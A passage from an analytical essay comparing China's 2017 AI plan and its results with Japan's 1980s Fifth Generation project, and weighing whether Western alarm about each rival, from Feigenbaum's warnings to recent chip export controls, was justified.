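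Chinese models nearly match American ones in contest mathematics. On the three mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used in April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%, 96% and 96%, against 100%, 96% and 99% for GPT-5.5. Chinese models have lagged more on long practical tasks than on these short, well-defined problems.

### Breakthroughs and leadership

The State Council wanted China to match the world's leaders in AI by 2020. Officials could make a fair case that it had done so in the technology of the time, since Chinese companies were strong in image and speech recognition. Soon afterwards, language models became the main area of competition, and Epoch AI's data show China up to 14 months behind in them.

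The plan's goal for 2025 was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. China met the technology goal. CAISI found in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the global frontier of open-weight models. According to the AI Index, DeepSeek's January 2025 model, R1, had briefly matched the best American system. R1 learned to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and software rewards the correct ones.

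Breakthroughs in basic theory are harder to find. OpenAI had been selling a reasoning model since September 2024 but kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek published the method behind its own model, R1, so researchers everywhere could build on it. This was a major contribution to engineering and open research. But R1 still belonged to the deep learning tradition that had impressed Beijing in 2016, so China met the 2025 goal only partly at best.

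China would miss its 2030 goal of being the world's main AI innovation centre if the deadline were December 2026. The AI Index counted 50 leading American models and 30 Chinese ones, and put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). The United States does not lead on every measure, however, as the index credited China with 41% of top papers. Chinese officials like to cite China's 60% share of the world's AI patents, but Frey's objection to patent targets also applies to that figure.

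Missing first place would still be a different kind of failure from Japan's. In 1992 nobody had built the machine that the Fifth Generation planners described. China has built most of what it set out to build, but is behind because American companies built it sooner. First place depends on what rivals do, so missing it would not by itself prove that China was incapable of reaching it.

### Use across the economy

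Beijing's newer policies put less weight on leading the world in AI and more on getting it used. The "AI Plus" action plan of August 2025 calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an analysis for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Arcesati interprets these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Laskai had interpreted the 2017 plan similarly.

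The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, came before China's legislature in March 2026. Shortly beforehand, Arcesati wrote that the plan was likely to favour AI in traditional industries such as manufacturing and mining, and heavy investment in domestic chips. In its proposals for the plan, the Communist Party also called on China to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research with AI".

Evidence of adoption is patchy. In 2023, 15% of Chinese enterprises used generative AI, according to *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024). Li said that more than 30% of manufacturers above a certain size were using AI by the end of 2025. In December 2026, his ministry again announced that the share among major manufacturers had "exceeded 30 percent". Either adoption barely grew in a year or the ministry was reusing an old figure, and neither is encouraging for a policy that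 aims for 70% by 2027.

Officials also report more than 400 models of humanoid robot, and shipments of over 100 million AI-equipped phones, computers and other devices in the first half of 2026. These are counts of products, and someone who replaces a broken phone adds to the shipment total without necessarily using the new phone's AI. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better test than the number of robots installed.

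She also sees signs of waste, as local governments short of cash have joined the campaign and many AI companies struggle to make a profit. When Zhu and colleagues tested their counting method on one Chinese region, they found that the core industry's revenue rose by 11.6% in 2024 but its profits fell by 2.1%. Firms selling computing power made a loss. These results could reflect the normal cost of investing early, as Zhu and colleagues believe, or overbuilding, and one year of data from one region is not enough to tell which.

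### What the 2017 plan caused

The plan deserves credit only for results that China would not have had without it. There is a reasonable case that it made a big difference. After 2017 the government set up pilot zones to encourage the use of AI in medicine, education and transport, as Science and Technology Daily's *AI Integration with Real Economy Fast Tracked* (2022) describes. By 2025 China had 11 national pilot zones and a national AI investment fund of RMB 60 billion. Cities offered AI companies money, universities trained more specialists, and public agencies bought products such as face recognition when private demand was still small.

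On the other hand, China's technology giants were investing heavily before the plan existed, and DeepSeek, one of the country's most famous AI companies, got little visible help from it. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund he had co-founded that used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips for its own computing. The science ministry had not picked DeepSeek to lead any of its national AI platforms, and the RMB 60 billion fund started in 2025, too late to have paid for R1.

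DeepSeek did depend on the state in one important way, because Liang hired mainly young graduates of Chinese universities, most of which are public. But those universities were strong in computing and mathematics long before 2017, and a four-year degree that opened in autumn 2018 would have produced its first graduates in 2022, only a year before DeepSeek began. The company is therefore good evidence that a leading Chinese laboratory could emerge without direct help from the plan, though it does little to show that the plan had no effect anywhere.

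Other laboratories had closer ties to the state. Epoch AI lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 as joint work with Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing. A later Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, topped a world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks largely by itself. This helped narrow the gap that Bloomberg Intelligence measured in June 2026.

Beijing and Chinese companies may not deserve all the credit for China's progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates capabilities that come from Chinese chips, talent and data from those derived from the United States. It focuses mostly on distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese laboratories gained much of their ability this way, American research partly explains how close they are to the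 frontier. The paper describes the influence as plausibly significant, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

On this evidence, the plan probably did more to spread AI through factories and local government than to create the leading models. A firmer conclusion would require yearly figures for the money, computing power and business each major laboratory received from the state. It would also require the investment plans companies had made before July 2017 and records of which researchers came through programmes the plan started.

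Comparing the pilot cities with cities outside the scheme would also help, provided the two groups were similar. Beijing, Shanghai and the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80% of the industry, and they were already rich in 2017. In a simple comparison, growth that would have happened anyway could easily look like an effect of the pilot zones.

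## Alarm: Western Reactions in the 1980s and After 2017

Alarm about a rival is excessive if people overrate what the rival can do, misread what it wants, or respond in a way that does not fit the danger. Each of these should be judged more by what a careful observer could have known at the time than by the outcome. It is fairly easy to tell what observers could have known in the 1980s, because several published their doubts in the same year as the most famous warning.

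### The 1983 warning and its critics

According to Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) argued that knowledge was becoming more important than material resources, and that Japan, which had few resources, had to lead in knowledge. Success would make Japan the world's dominant industrial power and might leave the United States as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". In a magazine version of the book, also called *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) wrote that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the information business, and they wanted an American plan at once.

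Feigenbaum and McCorduck had seen a much more modest operation in Tokyo in August 1982. ICOT's forty researchers shared one room with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals linked to a larger machine elsewhere. Some came from firms that expected the project to embarrass Japan and had lent staff only under pressure from MITI. The two reported all this candidly but gave more weight to Fuchi's leadership and to what they called Japan's national passion for knowledge.

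John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had also visited ICOT. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) expected the parallel logic machines to work, because building them was straightforward engineering. He doubted the project would reach its larger goal, which required discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked who at ICOT was working on giving computers common sense, his own field, he was told that no one was. He also objected to "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive.

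Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, made a similar forecast in The New York Review of Books that October. He expected remarkable Japanese hardware, though nothing radically ahead of American designs, and thought the prospects of full success were "very dim". Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied jokingly in an exchange of letters in December. They said that a robot companion for the elderly, which Weizenbaum had attacked, was an obvious send-up, but they did not defend their forecast.

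McCarthy and Weizenbaum were right about the hardware and the larger goal, and they needed no inside information. On the evidence available in 1983, Feigenbaum and McCorduck overrated the project. Readers had some reason to listen to their warning, though, since Japan had taken the lead in making cars and Feigenbaum knew the project well.

It is less clear whether they also misread Japan's aims. Garvey argues that American experts presented an open research project, with no plans for commercial products, as an economic threat. He suggests that funding was a motive. American AI researchers had lost much of their military funding in the 1970s after promising too much, and Feigenbaum found that warning of a threat could raise money when promises no longer did. Feigenbaum praised the project in a keynote speech in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense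 to warn about it. Weizenbaum pointed out that Feigenbaum had also co-founded two AI companies.

This is good evidence that Feigenbaum used the project to promote American AI, but not that he was insincere. He and McCorduck drew their economic interpretation partly from the Japanese committee, which had written openly about gaining bargaining power. They also said they preferred to see the project as an opportunity for Americans, not a crisis. Their mistake was to treat a long-term research project almost like the launch of an industry.

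### The Western programmes

Governments and companies responded on a large scale. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. Thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Garvey puts Britain's Alvey Programme at $500 million and the European Community's ESPRIT at $1.5 billion over five years. By his figures, the three public programmes together cost six times as much as the Japanese project.

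The 1983 book cannot have caused all this. Britain sent a delegation to Tokyo in October 1981, decided against joining the Japanese project and set up the committee that designed Alvey. The companies behind MCC organised it in 1982. According to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA's Robert Kahn had a plan for the Strategic Computing programme by September 1982. Japan's announcement gave people a reason to act, and the book later helped them win support for plans they already had.

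Kahn wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI software, and let applications emerge from them. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for military products. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had the plan rewritten around a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. Officials told computer scientists that the programme would also keep America ahead of Japan. Many of them welcomed the money but doubted the claims. Congress worried more about Japan than either the scientists or the Reagan administration did, according to a passage from Roland quoted in *What is DARPA’s Strategic Computing Program?* (2019).

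The plan was as ambitious as the Japanese one. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, guided by an expert system that applied 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems applied 50 to 100, so the new one had to be 70 to 140 times faster. Kahn's draft of May 1983 set a target for logic machines of 100 million inferences per second by 1990, which was also the bottom of ICOT's target range.

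McCarthy had advised against this kind of plan. He thought a programme modelled on the Moon landings would be disastrous in a field where nobody could tell which research would matter. He preferred funding researchers' own proposals, and recalled that the integrated circuits of his day came from an approach that had failed to win government support in 1960.

Strategic Computing did not produce the intelligent machines its planners wanted, and DARPA cut the AI work heavily in the late 1980s. But the program funded driverless-vehicle research that later projects built on, and a logistics planner that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA later said that the planner alone had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

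MCC's best-known project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which its builders were still extending decades later. Alvey supported the work behind the Harris corner detector, which became a standard computer vision method for finding corners in images. ESPRIT got companies and universities in different European countries to do research together, and the European Union kept that model in later programmes.

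This was respectable as research funding but out of proportion as a defence against Japan. Strategic Computing was also a poor fit, because a robot scout for the army does little against a commercial competitor. Garvey complains that Americans later called the Fifth Generation project a failure without holding their own programmes to the same standard. He quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered that programme a success because "We've got the money."

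### From the 2017 plan to export controls

Warnings about Chinese AI spread quickly after the State Council published its plan. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, found fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" from before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. They quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, who warned in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and surpass it by 2025.

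The years 2020 and 2025 were the plan's first two deadlines, but Schmidt's prediction for 2025 went further than the plan, which called for China to lead only in some fields by then. He also treated a government's goals as a forecast, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck had done.

Some Americans objected early. The head of a technology trade group called such fears "grounded in hysteria". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve the United States better. *China Worries* (2018), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, recalled the anguish over the Fifth Generation project in Silicon Valley, where the blogger had written newspaper editorials. It judged that the fears of Japan had been considerably overblown.

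Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021, the commission called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them. Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, was among the officials behind the controls.

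After ChatGPT appeared a month later, some officials began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They thought it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it might gain a lasting advantage over all others, even if its lead was only a few months.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week, the investor Marc Andreessen had called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Unlike ICOT in 1983, DeepSeek had a product that anyone could download and test. The Sputnik comparison was still misleading, because the Soviet Union reached orbit before the United States, while R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

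People drew different lessons from R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it showed that the president had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had hampered American companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted tighter chip controls, while Nvidia called the controls misguided and wanted to sell its chips more widely.

Schmidt's forecast for 2025 had still not come true by December 2026, when the best Chinese models were some months behind. But Chinese companies had become close competitors, which those who called the alarm hysteria had not expected. The post-2017 alarm overstated China's speed, but it was far more accurate about China's ability than the 1983 alarm had been about Japan's.

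### Who gained from the race story

Garvey's charge against Feigenbaum has a modern counterpart. Transformer reports that technology companies have used the race with China to seek contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

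In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release, said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The claim appeared on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The argument depends on how long the tests would have taken. With a lead of seven or eight months, American developers would probably have stayed ahead even after a few weeks of testing.

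Self-interest is a good reason to check a company's claims about China, but it doesn't show whether they are true, and Transformer accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns. The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to China, so it has a motive to play down the danger of those sales, while a model developer may gain from keeping the chips away from Chinese competitors.

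Transformer makes a stronger case that Washington misread Beijing's aims. China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and the new Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for one giant project. Its main planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine. Matt Sheehan, who wrote about the 2017 plan in 2018, says the Communist Party has long asked how AI can serve its economic, political and social goals about five years ahead.

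This evidence against a secret state race to AGI is persuasive but not conclusive, because governments do not publish all their plans and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. It also addresses only part of the alarm, since a military rival can gain a good deal from AI without trying to build AGI. Garvey observed in March 2018 that the Chinese threat "may have some substance", citing the 2017 plan's goal of world leadership and its policy of combining civilian and military technology.

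Transformer also reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said Washington's new plan had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. The plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. If each side expects the other to race, each has less reason to slow down, so the expectation can help cause a race.

### An ally and a rival

In *What the 1980s ‘Japan Panic’ Tells Us About Today’s ‘China Threat’*, published in The Diplomat in May 2026, Jeremy Daum replaces "Japan" with "China" in a 1988 passage by the columnist Jack Anderson. The result reads like a current opinion piece. It contrasts a nation of engineers with a nation of lawyers and hints at deliberate economic conquest, which Anderson admitted he could not prove. Daum also quotes Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, warning that American children might be left to "sweep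 up around Japanese computers".

Adam Thierer had noticed the same habit in his 2021 Mercatus Center essay on "Japan Inc.", which lists recent books whose titles seem to have replaced Japan with China. In 1987, members of Congress showed their hostility toward Japan by smashing Japanese electronics with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Thierer wants readers to separate serious analysis from fear-mongering, and he opposes answering China with large industrial plans like those Americans once admired in Japan. He also points out that the writers who worried about Japan gave almost no thought to China as a future power.

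Daum and Thierer show that Americans describe an Asian competitor in much the same words regardless of the facts. That is a good reason to distrust the words, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim about China is false. Both writers acknowledge large differences between Japan and China.

The most important difference is military. Japan had, as Prospect puts it, "sub-contracted its defence" to the United States, along with much of its foreign policy. If ICOT had built its thinking machine, American companies would have lost sales, but American forces would not have had to face it in a war. China is a nuclear-armed rival that seeks control of Taiwan, and software that helps it find targets or break into computers would matter even if Chinese companies never sold it abroad. A response aimed at Chinese military power therefore has a clearer purpose than Strategic Computing had against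 Japan.

### What the export controls changed

Export controls make it harder to judge from later events whether the alarm was justified. If Chinese models are behind partly because Chinese companies cannot buy the best chips, the gap does not show that the alarm was baseless.

If China's lag is eight months and the controls added three of them, China would have been five months behind without the controls. It would have been ahead, as Schmidt predicted for 2025, only if the controls added more than eight months. They could also have shortened the lag, if a shortage of chips led Chinese engineers to find methods that need fewer of them. Sacks has a related worry, that the controls encourage China to build its own chips.

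Estimating *x* from the trend is difficult because Epoch AI's comparison of frontier models starts in 2023, after the controls began, and does not cover the gap before them.

DeepSeek's R1 reveals little about what a Chinese laboratory could do under the stricter chip controls of October 2023, though DeepSeek is the most common evidence offered that the controls failed. *China's AI Talent Strategy Today* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2026) notes that the company built a high-performance model despite the restrictions. But when DeepSeek was buying its chips, the controls still allowed sales of the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and which Washington did not ban until October 2023. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s. Its parent fund, High-Flyer, also owned 10,000 advanced chips that predated the controls.

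There is also evidence that the controls had an effect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was the company's problem. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would not make sense for them to bet everything on ever more computing power. Her explanation includes money as well as chips, so the controls cannot account for the whole difference. They probably slowed the leading Chinese laboratories, but it seems unlikely that those laboratories would otherwise be in the lead.
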